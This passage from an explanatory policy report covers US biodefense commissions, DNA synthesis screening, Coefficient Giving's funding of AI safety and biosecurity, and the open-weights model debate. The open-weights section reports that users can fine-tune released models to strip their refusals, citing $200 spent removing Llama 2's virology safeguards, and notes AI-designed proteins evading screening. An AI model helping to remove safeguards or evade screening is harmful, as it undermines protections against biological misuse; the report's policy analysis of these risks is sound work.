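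Neither subject was near the top of their list. The recommendations they highlighted concern White House leadership, a regularly updated strategy, cleaner indoor air, vaccines and drugs, critical infrastructure, and the replacement of BioWatch, a network of air sensors that they call a waste of money. Screening is one of four items under a broader heading, while defense against organisms from space has its own recommendation. The report opens with an imagined attack on July 4, 2025, in which a genetically modified virus kills at least 280,000 Americans and AI plays no part.

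Two years later the commissioners gave AI much more weight. On June 4, 2026, they held a public meeting on AI. The Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026) advertised the meeting and warned that AI was lowering barriers to knowledge. In July the commissioners made AI the sixteenth priority of their Apollo Program for Biodefense, a 2021 plan for technologies they believe could end pandemics within a decade.

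*An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, treats AI mainly as a threat. The commissioners write that language models can give meaningful technical guidance on engineering pathogens, and that people with modest scientific backgrounds produce much stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they have a leading model. They cite no source for the second claim. Even if it is right, a better plan is still far from success in the lab, as the novices in Hong's trial found. The commissioners also cite 2025 research in which AI-designed proteins evaded most commercial screening programs, and they want screening to adapt.

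But they make more proposals for using AI as a defense. They want it to spot unusual patterns in data on human, animal and plant disease, speed up the design of drugs and vaccines, and help investigators trace an outbreak to its source. These uses would also help in an ordinary epidemic, so a reader who doubts that chatbots help terrorists has no particular reason to oppose them.

The commissioners observe that no federal rule requires AI developers to assess biological risk before releasing a model, but they do not ask for one. They ask instead for secure facilities to test closed, open-weights and specialized biological models before release, and for government and companies to share more information about threats. They note that no company oversees the use of open-weights models, and conclude that no single measure can close the gaps. Many defenders of open weights could accept that conclusion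 but might be less happy with a law based on it.

OpenAI clearly influenced the brief. Three of the ten works in the endnotes are OpenAI publications, and OpenAI released one of them on the day of the June meeting. The proposals could still be sound, but the company has its own model for life-science research and would benefit if the government adopted such models for defense.

### Finding out who did it

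Nine weeks after the imagined attack of 2024, the congressional inquiry still has not identified the country or terrorist group responsible. The commissioners have been concerned for years about attribution, which means determining who or what caused an outbreak. A government can hardly retaliate against an attacker it cannot identify, and this weakens deterrence.

The 2024 *Blueprint* recommends a standing process for national leaders to decide who was to blame for a biological attack. It also recommends making the FBI responsible for the National Bioforensic Analysis Center, the federal laboratory that examines evidence from biological crimes, and updating the investigative tools of the Postal Inspection Service, which became relevant to biodefense after the anthrax letters of 2001.

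Attribution also appeals to people whose concern is not terrorism. George (2023), the Commission's executive director, told a House hearing that several technologies the Commission had recommended, including widespread genetic sequencing, could help investigate the origins of a pandemic. People who suspect a laboratory leak in Wuhan need many of the same forensic tools as people who expect a deliberate attack.

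AI complicates this work. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the Commission's *Seeking the Source* (2026), AI can already design new biological threats and could design agents that existing attribution methods miss, but it can also help those methods keep pace. The first claim is strong, since a design is a threat only if it works and someone can make it. The second claim is more cautious but more troubling for deterrence.

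The July brief lists possible remedies. Investigators would need reference collections of sequences, methods for identifying the laboratory an organism came from, and software that can tell a natural sequence from one that AI generated or improved. The commissioners also want biological design tools to leave a watermark, a hidden mark in their output that shows where it came from. A watermark would help most with users who run a tool unmodified. Anyone able to modify an open-weights tool might remove the watermark, so it is a weaker defense against people with the most reason to hide.

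### The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) describes it as an independent commission in the legislative branch, required to review advances in emerging biotechnology and related technologies. The commissioners state their purpose more combatively in the NSCEB's *About the Commissioners*, promising practical recommendations "to preserve American dominance in this field".

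The commission's membership, like the law, is bipartisan. Four of the eleven commissioners serve in Congress. The Republicans are Senator Todd Young of Indiana, who chairs the commission, and Representative Stephanie Bice of Oklahoma. The Democrats are Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Ro Khanna, both of California. The other seven commissioners come from industry, universities, defense and intelligence. They include Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, Angela Belcher, a bioengineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Dov Zakheim, a Pentagon comptroller under George W. Bush.

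The biotechnology commission had far more resources than the Biodefense Commission. According to the National Law Review, it drew on more than 1,800 consultations, classified and public material, site visits across the country, and meetings with foreign governments. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, reported that it also had the National Academies study AI and biotechnology in national defense. Its staff published papers during its work, with a notice that these did not necessarily represent the commissioners' official positions.

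The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, in April 2025. Its introduction argues that China is closing the gap and that the United States must win the race. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) reported the commissioners' warning that the country would lose its lead within three years without urgent action. According to Fierce Biotech's *Congressional commission urges $15B, more action to maintain US biotech advantage*, their main request was $15 billion in federal spending over five years to draw in more private capital.

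The NSCEB discusses AI mainly as a way to speed up biotechnology. Its commissioners expect the two together to change defense, manufacturing, food and medicine, and they want that to happen first in the United States. They write more often about a rival country benefiting from AI than about an attacker using it, which is the scenario the Biodefense Commission describes.

### A screening enforcer in the Commerce Department

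Staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) studied DNA orders before the commissioners reported. The staff paper *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024) noted that the HHS guidance and the industry consortium's protocol differed, and found no codified way for a company to alert officials to a suspicious order. A second NSCEB paper, *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), looked beyond checks on customers and sequences and cited a program through which the aviation industry shares safety data.

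In Chapter 4 of its final report, the NSCEB turns such complaints into a proposal. In the section *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, it argues that the government relies on blunt tools. Official lists of dangerous organisms work poorly for risks that nobody yet understands. Guidance goes out of date quickly, and HHS took 13 years to update its own on screening. Several agencies share responsibility for DNA synthesis, and many of the agencies responsible for biosafety and biosecurity regard that work as secondary to their main jobs.

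Recommendation 4.4A therefore asks Congress to direct the executive branch to advance safe and secure biotechnology. The commissioners suggest a new body in the Department of Commerce with five responsibilities:

1. Look for new risks, using laboratory tests, a no-fault system for reporting problems, and a channel for whistleblowers.
2. Pay for research on safety and security, including machine learning that can judge how worrying an unfamiliar sequence is.
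3. Develop best practices and encourage laboratories and companies to adopt them.
4. Take over scattered policies, starting with the enforcement of DNA synthesis screening and oversight of the most dangerous organisms.
5. Work with other countries on standards and on preventing misuse.

The commissioners chose Commerce for its culture of promoting innovation and its experience with technical standards through NIST. They also want the same body to support inventors and police them, which is a familiar risk in American government. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NSCEB responds that specialists close to the technology will write better rules than agencies for which the subject is a distraction. That argument is plausible for technical standards but less convincing for penalties.

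NSTM-6 later adopted part of this design without Congress by assigning the technical work to NIST, which is in the Commerce Department. But it left other duties with HHS, the Department of Agriculture and the FBI, so the work remains divided in much the way the NSCEB had criticized.

The same section contains the NSCEB's clearest comment on AI policy. The commissioners cite the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training as an example of what happens when technology advances faster than oversight. They count moratoria among the government's blunt tools and write that innovators who stop unexpectedly lose "time, money, and public trust". The commissioners show little sympathy for the pause, but someone who signed the letter could still support their screening proposal as written.

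### Why the commissioners could agree

Framing the issues as national security made agreement easier. Khanna, a progressive, and Bice, a conservative, probably wouldn't write a joint bill on discrimination by algorithms, but both can oppose terrorists and want the United States to stay ahead of China. Agreement is even easier for the former officials on the Biodefense Commission, because none of them has to win votes or answer to party leaders.

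Industry had reasons to help, since firms that already screened wanted competitors to bear the same cost. The NSCEB reports that companies are "united" in wanting measured, enforceable and standardized rules for DNA synthesis. Emily Leproust, chief executive of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, has complained that some companies are "not good actors". ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* quotes her in support of a screening bill. The wider biotechnology industry also stood to receive much of the new investment. In June 2025, Bio.News' *NSCEB members tell BIO 2025 about biotech and national security* described two commissioners presenting their case at the convention of BIO, the association Greenwood used to run.

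The commissioners also avoided a vote on AI itself, because the case for screening did not depend on one. They did not have to rank their proposals strictly either. A commission that lists 185 action items can satisfy almost all its members, because it can include each member's concern without dropping another's. Officials with a fixed budget do have to choose among the proposals.

### Who was not in the room

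No commissioner on either body represented the AI ethics camp, developers of open-weights models, patients or community laboratories, where amateurs do biology outside universities and companies. The NSCEB may have consulted some people from these groups, but consultation gives a person much less influence than a seat, and the recommendations reflect this to some extent.

Community laboratories appear in the NSCEB's section on harms, in a cheerful passage that invites readers to join the "biorevolution" and mentions people who discover biotechnology in places such as a library. But the forums proposed for identifying gaps in oversight are for "industry and academia". Customer screening could be hardest on small laboratories with no university to vouch for their buyers, and someone from such a laboratory might have asked for a fair way to prove a legitimate use. A defender of open weights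 might have asked the Biodefense Commission for the evidence behind its claim about stronger weapons plans, and for an estimate of the marginal risk over existing tools.

The Biodefense Commission wants monitoring of DNA suppliers, benchtop machines and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. Its July brief treats this as a security matter and does not discuss how long the data should be kept or what else the government might do with it. AI ethics researchers would probably have asked who would oversee the monitoring.

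Opposition also came from the right. The New American's *Congressional Panel Charts Path to Biosecurity State* attacked the NSCEB's report and compared its vision to the World Economic Forum's "Fourth Industrial Revolution". The magazine is an unreliable source on what the NSCEB proposed, but its hostility shows that a bipartisan panel can still fail to represent much of the public.

### What became of the recommendations

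BioCentury noted that the NSCEB's commissioners had finished their report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding to leading universities, cut deeply into the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and pushed out a quarter of the FDA's staff. Agreement about the race with China did not prevent these cuts, and a Republican senator was asking for a large public investment in biotechnology while a Republican administration dismantled some of the institutions that would have used it.

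Congress was more receptive to restrictions on Chinese companies. The defense act that Trump signed in December 2025 limits federal purchases from biotechnology firms that the government considers security risks, a policy the NSCEB had supported. By November 2026, Congress still had not required every supplier to screen its orders. According to ARI, one of the pending screening bills would also have OSTP plan the consolidation of biosecurity oversight that the NSCEB recommended.

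On September 9, 2026, 17 months after the NSCEB's report came out, two House Republicans wrote to the Department of Energy, the NIH and the National Science Foundation. They were Brian Babin of Texas, who chairs the House Science Committee, and Rich McCormick of Georgia, who leads its investigations subcommittee. Mondaq reported that they asked whether the agencies had implemented the NSCEB's recommendations, what threats and gaps they saw, and whether they needed new powers or money.

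Fifteen days later, three NSCEB commissioners, Young, Bice and Khanna, announced two bills with Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat. Young and Hassan introduced the bills in the Senate, and the other three introduced them in the House. According to the National Law Review, the Protecting Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure Act (H.R. 10569 and S. 5502) would give the Department of Homeland Security 45 days to develop and carry out a plan for protecting the industry. Officials would identify the companies and other groups involved, tell them which existing protections apply, and make sure they are represented on the relevant councils.

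The Protecting Biological Data as Critical Infrastructure Act (H.R. 10568 and S. 5522) would put the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of securing systems that hold genomic sequences and other sensitive biometric data. The agency would also train federal staff, including on ethical questions. That gives people concerned about privacy a reason to support the bill, but its sponsors publicly emphasized threats from outsiders. Starks (2026), in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*, quoted Young on "foreign threats" and noted that two large companies, Boston Scientific and Amgen, had disclosed cyberattacks in the previous two months.

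Supporters gave up little to back these bills, which do not even add biotechnology to the 16 official sectors of critical infrastructure and contain no rule for DNA orders or AI models. The bills are good evidence that members of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) can still legislate across party lines, but weaker evidence that they can do so when an industry has to accept new duties. The sponsors also started late. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and the commission had scheduled itself to close in late 2026.

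## Funders that support both AI safety and biosecurity

Since 2020 the Biodefense Commission has accepted at least $14.1 million from Open Philanthropy, by far the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Several other organizations that argue for DNA screening have also taken its money, so these groups' endorsements may reflect one donor's opinion rather than several independent ones.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) put the organization's giving so far at $7 billion. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million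 from donors other than Good Ventures.

### Why one funder chose both causes

Coefficient's staff compare causes before they look at individual grants. They ask how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how much philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much additional money could achieve. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) applied one argument to both AI and biotechnology. Companies are rewarded quickly for advancing either technology, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people. Companies therefore spend too little on safety, and donors can fill the gap.

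The organization began working on both causes around 2015, when few other donors were interested. Berger told Smith that people found the concern with AI "really weird" at the time, but that his colleagues thought a small probability of an enormous outcome justified it. The same reasoning applies to engineered pandemics. Followers of effective altruism, a movement that uses reason and evidence to work out how to do the most good, often rank causes this way, and many early employees were sympathetic to the movement.

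Coefficient Giving's staff also hold more than one view of the danger. In a 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient warned that AI could lower barriers for people seeking new biological weapons, and named increasingly capable AI systems themselves as a further source of risk. The page for its AI program, *Navigating Transformative AI*, mentions misuse and loss of control in the same sentence. People focused on misuse and people focused on misalignment can disagree in public while applying to Coefficient for money, and some of their agreement on biological safeguards probably began there.

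Coefficient's grantmakers can't easily check whether they have chosen well. They can measure the lead in people's blood when they fund work on lead poisoning, but nobody can measure a fall in the probability of a bioterrorist attack. Coefficient concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis is less informative for such work, so its staff rely more on qualitative comparison. This makes a few people's judgment very important, and more so as decisions speed up. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

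### The size of the two budgets

The budgets reveal a priority that a joint statement would hide. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which dates from around the start of September 2026, its commitments were as follows:

| Year | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
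| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

In both complete years, AI received more than five times as much as biosecurity. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for a new organization, Resolution, where Geoffrey Irving will lead research on alignment. That grant is about as large as everything Coefficient had reported committing to biosecurity so far that year. Its biosecurity funding is growing at a similar rate to its AI funding, but it clearly does not treat biosecurity as a substitute for work on AI systems. Coefficient is therefore unlikely to agree with defenders of open weights who hope that DNA screening will make limits on AI models unnecessary.

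The totals in its public database are less useful. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists more than 140 biosecurity grants worth over $260 million. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy listed more than 120, worth over $200 million. The total grew by roughly $60 million, but the organization committed far more than that over the same period, so the total must lag behind or leave some grants out. For AI, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* listed more than 320 grants worth over $450 million in 2025. Coefficient now lists more than 570 grants but gives no dollar figure.

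Coefficient is by far the largest philanthropic donor to AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates from public grants that Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. That is somewhat more than Coefficient's own figure, perhaps because the digest included a second fund for global catastrophic risks. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million.

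### What the money does for screening

DNA synthesis screening is a small part of Coefficient's biosecurity program, whose page lists it beside research oversight and stronger norms against biological weapons. Much of the rest goes to protective equipment, ultraviolet light that disinfects shared rooms, and genetic sequencing to detect new pathogens. A list of grants from Open Philanthropy includes $2.3 million for a possible antiviral drug at the company Exscientia and $754,525 for a study of ultraviolet light at the University of Pretoria. People who think AI adds nothing to biological risk could support nearly all of this work.

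Sentinel Bio concentrates much more on screening. Its staff explained their strategy in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that did not pay them for it. With research partners, they assessed more than 200 other points where someone might interrupt an attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. The staff counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security. In a field that small, a few donors will inevitably fund a large share of the experts.

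The guide's footnotes disclose that Sentinel has funded Fourth Eon Bio, a company that tries to judge sequences by function. Sentinel is also supporting work on a credential that would let researchers prove their legitimacy once and then use the proof with many DNA suppliers and AI platforms. The guide gives no amounts for either.

These projects could make agreement easier by lowering the cost of screening. Checking customers costs more than checking sequences, and the guide cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer. Sentinel's staff write that it is much easier to argue for a mandate when donors have already paid for free screening tools. Industry's willingness to accept screening may therefore depend partly on continued philanthropy, although the large DNA companies were screening before these donors got involved.

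Sentinel also co-funded Hong's trial, in which novices with AI did no better on the core laboratory tasks than novices without it. The researchers published this result, though it could have disappointed a donor who wanted alarming evidence. Sentinel's staff report it plainly in the guide and add that they would bet on its being the last null result of its kind, a prediction skeptics can hold them to.

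### A donor that failed and a donor with a stake

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and AI and biological risk were among its main interests. By the end of June it reported about $130 million in grants and investments, and for most of the year it seemed likely to rival Open Philanthropy in size. FTX collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned, and some recipients worried that the exchange's creditors would want the money back. Afterwards, organizations in both fields depended even more on Open Philanthropy.

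The OpenAI Foundation is becoming a second large donor. It owns a large stake in OpenAI and pledged $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience when the company restructured in October 2025. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience work, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the foundation has announced $130 million in grants so far and plans to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Jacob Trefethen, whom it hired from Coefficient, leads its life-sciences work. Berger acknowledged to Smith that the two funders' interests overlap.

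The foundation's position is more awkward than Coefficient's because its wealth rises with the value of OpenAI. A policy that places duties on DNA suppliers costs OpenAI almost nothing. The foundation's staff may sincerely think screening is the best available safeguard, and they may be right, but they would have a harder time supporting a rule that slowed the company's releases. Coefficient also has ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Smith described Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to receive much of the money that they and their colleagues donate if the company goes public. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation".

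### Grants to people who argue for biological safeguards

The table lists grants that Open Philanthropy published before it changed its name. The list is incomplete, and the grants supported these organizations' work in general, most of which is unrelated to DNA orders.

| Recipient | Grants |
|---|---|
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | $2.97 million (2020), $1.35 million (2021), $5.2 million over two years (2022), $4.6 million over two years (2025) |
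| SecureBio | $4 million over three years (November 2024); $3.43 million and $570,000 for early detection of pathogens (by 2025) |
| Council on Strategic Risks | $6.53 million for fellowships, policy and operations (by 2025); $141,222 for a fellowship (2024) |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $5.12 million (by 2025) |
| MIT Media Lab | $264,000 (by 2025) |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $86,981 for a scholars' program (2024) |

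The commission's figures come from Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense* and a later Open Philanthropy notice. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio* describes the three-year grant as general support, which a recipient can spend as it thinks best. SecureBio built the virology test on which AI models outscored experts, and it also received $37,000 from Open Philanthropy's AI program for AI benchmarks. The Johns Hopkins entry is misleading on its own because Open Philanthropy had already given the center $16 million in 2017.

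The Nuclear Threat Initiative has also received biosecurity money from Open Philanthropy. It created the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which develops a free screening tool called the Common Mechanism. Coefficient's listings do not readily show a grant to IBBIS, but Coefficient doesn't publish every grant it makes. Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science* presents IBBIS to other donors, entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth.

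IFP's visible connections are through people and joint projects. Coefficient recently hired Caleb Watney, an IFP co-founder, to lead its work on AI policy in Washington. IFP and Sentinel jointly invite applications from people who want to build the tools the guide describes. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank, helped organize the June 2026 open letter for mandatory screening. The signatories of FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include Sentinel's two co-founders, and Zaremba and Trefethen from the OpenAI Foundation. The signatories listed their jobs but not their employers' funders, which would have helped readers judge how many independent groups had signed.

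Even a full list of grants would not always show whether a signatory is independent of a funder. One signatory, Sayash Kapoor, studies AI at Princeton and is well known for his skepticism about inflated claims for it. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* includes $863,143 to Princeton in September 2024 for an AI benchmark, without naming the researchers. The grant to his university doesn't show that Kapoor depends on the funder, but calling him independent would require knowing who received the money. The same caution applies to Kevin Esvelt, who works at the MIT Media Lab.

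Some of the evidence for mandatory screening also comes from people and organizations with ties to these funders. Sentinel's staff cite analyses by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe to show that mandatory screening is worth its cost. They report that in Britain it would avoid £3.50 in harm for every £1 spent. Open Philanthropy has given money to both the center and RAND. Sentinel also worked with Rocco Casagrande, who co-wrote the Deloitte paper on oversight of DNA constructs, to model how much safety improves as more suppliers screen. These links don't show that any of the calculations are wrong, but they are a reason to want someone with other funding to repeat them.

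### Fellows in Congress and RAND's part in the executive order

The best-known criticism of this network came from Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon, who wrote in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped start. Some of the fellows worked for legislators preparing AI bills. Critics he quoted feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention toward remote catastrophes and away from the harm AI companies were already doing. Open Philanthropy's spokesman stressed that Horizon was a separate organization.

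That December, Bordelon reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND acknowledged that its staff had contributed. RAND has advised the government since the 1940s, and its publications carry a notice that its findings do not necessarily reflect the interests of clients or donors.

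These replies answer the charge of direct control better than the charge of influence. A donor who never instructs a fellow still helps decide which kind of expert is available when a senator's office needs one. Berger sees this as a benefit. He told Smith that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators might later hire the people it has trained. He also thinks philanthropy should support "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical case but not necessarily the support of most voters. This is a reasonable defense of paying for malaria research abroad, but it's less reassuring about staff who work on legislation, since Congress is supposed to answer to majorities.

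The criticism applies less well to the screening of DNA orders than to the rest of the executive order. Bordelon's second article was largely about the requirement that developers report on their most powerful models, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order. Trump's officials took up screening again, though they had little sympathy for the people who had advised Biden. If funded advisers had been the only reason for screening, it should have disappeared along with the reporting requirement.

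### How much the shared money matters

The Biodefense Commission, SecureBio, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience share a donor, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four wholly independent groups would be. Their staff may have reached the same view separately, but the donor chooses whom to support and presumably prefers people who share its priorities. This selection makes a field look more unanimous than it is, even when nobody changes their mind for money. Specialists who think the subject is overrated would find it harder to get a grant and so are less likely to appear at a hearing.

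The donors did not necessarily create the support for screening. Companies were screening DNA orders more than a decade before Open Philanthropy began its biosecurity work, and their income comes from customers. Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which wanted a federal body to enforce screening. One of its commissioners, Eric Schmidt, funds AI safety through Schmidt Sciences, though the foundation's AI program focuses more on speeding up the technology.

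The donors and the organizations they fund have also sometimes disagreed with the government and with one another. In June 2026, Sentinel's staff argued against publishing a list of the suppliers that screen, because they think uncertainty about which suppliers screen deters attackers. But the White House's national policy, NSTM-6, provides for such a list. Gigi Gronvall, whose center at Johns Hopkins has taken millions from Open Philanthropy, responded to the new policy by calling for more money for defenses other than screening.

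Shared funding matters most where outsiders cannot check the evidence. Sentinel's staff say that several unpublished tests confirm that screening across the industry is inadequate. They helped with one test and reviewed the evidence from two others. They have good reason to keep the details private, since publishing them could show an attacker where the weaknesses are. But legislators then have to trust the people who saw the results, who work for an organization that wants a mandate. If Congress pays for the testing that the White House has assigned to NIST, legislators will have a second opinion from people who are not paid by any of these donors.

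## DNA synthesis screening in the debate over open-weights models

The biggest biosecurity funders want limits on AI models as well as DNA screening. Some defenders of open-weights models hope that defenses such as screening will make those limits unnecessary. Sayash Kapoor, who signed the June 2026 letter for mandatory screening that FAI helped organize, developed much of the case for this view with Arvind Narayanan, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton. The argument has four steps:

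1. Once developers release a model's weights, they cannot recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards.
2. Much of the information that a model could give an attacker is already public.
3. An attacker still needs physical materials and the ability to use them.
4. A safeguard at the physical stage therefore protects against every model, at less cost to openness than limits on the models themselves.

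### Why defenders of open models look downstream

People on both sides accept that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues explained in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that developers can ask websites to stop offering a model but cannot retrieve the copies people already have. Users can run those copies on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they ask. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose) until it no longer refuses requests. The paper's 25 authors included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, who had no reason to exaggerate these problems. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), researchers at MIT needed only $200 worth of computing to remove Llama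 2's safeguards on virology questions.

Seger and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a developer should withhold a model's weights if the model could materially help someone develop a biological weapon and that danger outweighs the benefits of release. The weights would stay closed at least until society has better defenses. Defenders of open weights also accept that safeguards inside a model fail easily, but they argue that the important safeguards therefore belong outside the model.

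In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model has no information about why someone is making a request, which applies to closed models as well as open ones. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask concerns general biology, so a model that never helped bioterrorists would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Narayanan and Kapoor added that information about making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, succeeding in the laboratory and releasing the pathogen.

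Kapoor and his co-authors also doubted that information is the main barrier, and suggested that stronger interventions may be available downstream. Synthesis screening is an obvious candidate. Unlike any future limit on releases, it also works against the misuse of models that are already public.

Open weights would keep the benefits that Kapoor and colleagues list: outside researchers can study the models, small companies can build on them, and a handful of developers do not decide for everyone what a model may say. Narayanan and Kapoor went further in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", arguing that attempts to stop powerful models from spreading would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few companies, and that governments should make society more resilient instead.

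They acknowledged that a company running a closed model can monitor what users ask and identify malicious ones afterwards, which they considered a notable safety advantage. They also conceded that downstream defenses such as DNA screening push costs onto the rest of society. In their view, AI developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of those costs, but the law has no way to make them.

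### Marginal risk in six steps

How much it matters that information is already public depends on what an open model adds to it. Kapoor and colleagues wanted anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to compare them with existing technology, such as web search, or with closed models. They adapted a method from computer security and divided it into six steps. For a beginner who wants to make a biological weapon with an open model's help, the analysis would have looked roughly like this in early 2024:

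| Step | Biological weapons, early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | An amateur with few resources asks an open model for information and advice. |
| Describe the risk without open models | Virus genomes and scientific papers are already public. |
| Describe existing defenses | Most large DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily. |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | Two studies found no significant advantage over the internet in getting the information needed. |
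| Ask how easily society could defend against new risk | Governments could require screening and improve it. |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Models may improve quickly, and laboratory skill may become less of a barrier. |

Kapoor's team checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The one on biology, by Anjali Gopal and colleagues at MIT, identified a threat and described existing defenses at least in part, but lacked the other four steps. Kapoor's team said these gaps did not make the study wrong, but they meant it could not show on its own that open models had made society less safe.

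The framework does not always favor open models. When the same researchers applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk, because open models had already caused clear harm and good defenses were hard to find.

It leaves some large decisions to its users, however. It has no rule for how much added risk is too much, and its creators acknowledged that it cannot be used to weigh risk against the benefits of release. The choice of baseline can also determine the result. A new open model may add little risk compared with last year's open model but a good deal compared with a search engine, so each release in a series could pass while the total risk grew. The creators also left out AI takeover scenarios, which they called speculative but which the misalignment camp fears most. MIRI (2024), the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote to the federal government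 that spring mainly about the risk of losing human control over powerful AI systems.

### The federal review of open weights

MIRI was responding to a consultation that President Biden had ordered in 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public how it should treat models with widely available weights. It received 362 comments, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

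Civil liberties groups and defenders of open software made similar arguments about evidence. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) warned against broad regulation based on speculative risks and asked for more rigorous research into marginal risks. It also said the First Amendment may restrict what the government can do about published models. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, compared the dispute with earlier ones over encryption and predicted that restrictions on open models would slow innovation without reducing the risk.

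Hugging Face (2024) set out when an open model could be more dangerous than one that users reach only through a company's servers. One condition is that the attacker needs to fine-tune the model in ways the company does not allow. Another is that the company's safeguards withstand basic attempts to get around them. The second condition is a fair point about marginal risk, because a closed model with weak safeguards may be little safer than an open one. It also means that as companies get better at protecting closed models, the relative risk from open ones grows.

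The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted the marginal-risk test and cited Kapoor's paper. It agreed that current models did not seem to help substantially with planning a biological attack, but called their present ability "a poor proxy" for what models would soon be able to do. It noted that nobody had tested models trained specifically on virology literature, or language models combined with specialized biological tools. Laboratory work was also becoming more automated, which could make information more valuable to an attacker. The center therefore asked for narrow rules aimed at pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and suggested that the government consider export controls on models with certain dangerous abilities.

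In a report published on July 30, NTIA (2024) sided mostly with the defenders of open weights. In *Public Safety*, the section on weapons and cyberattacks, NTIA acknowledged that people could strip an open model's safeguards and that nobody could reverse a release. However, it found the marginal risk unclear and pointed out that physically producing a pathogen still requires expertise and laboratory equipment. NTIA recommended against prohibiting releases at that time, because a ban would make it harder to gather evidence. It wanted the government to collect evidence about risks, evaluate it, and act if necessary. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, welcomed the report and said that many of the arguments for restrictions lacked concrete evidence.

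NTIA's finding that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over public information quickly went out of date. Within a year, Anthropic and OpenAI had added precautions because they could not rule out such uplift in their newest models. That supports the Johns Hopkins center's warning about relying on models' present abilities, although the laboratory evidence is still mixed. NTIA's plan to wait and watch also has a weakness specific to open weights. By the time the government has evidence that a released model is dangerous, it can no longer do anything about that model and can rely only on downstream protections such as DNA synthesis screening.

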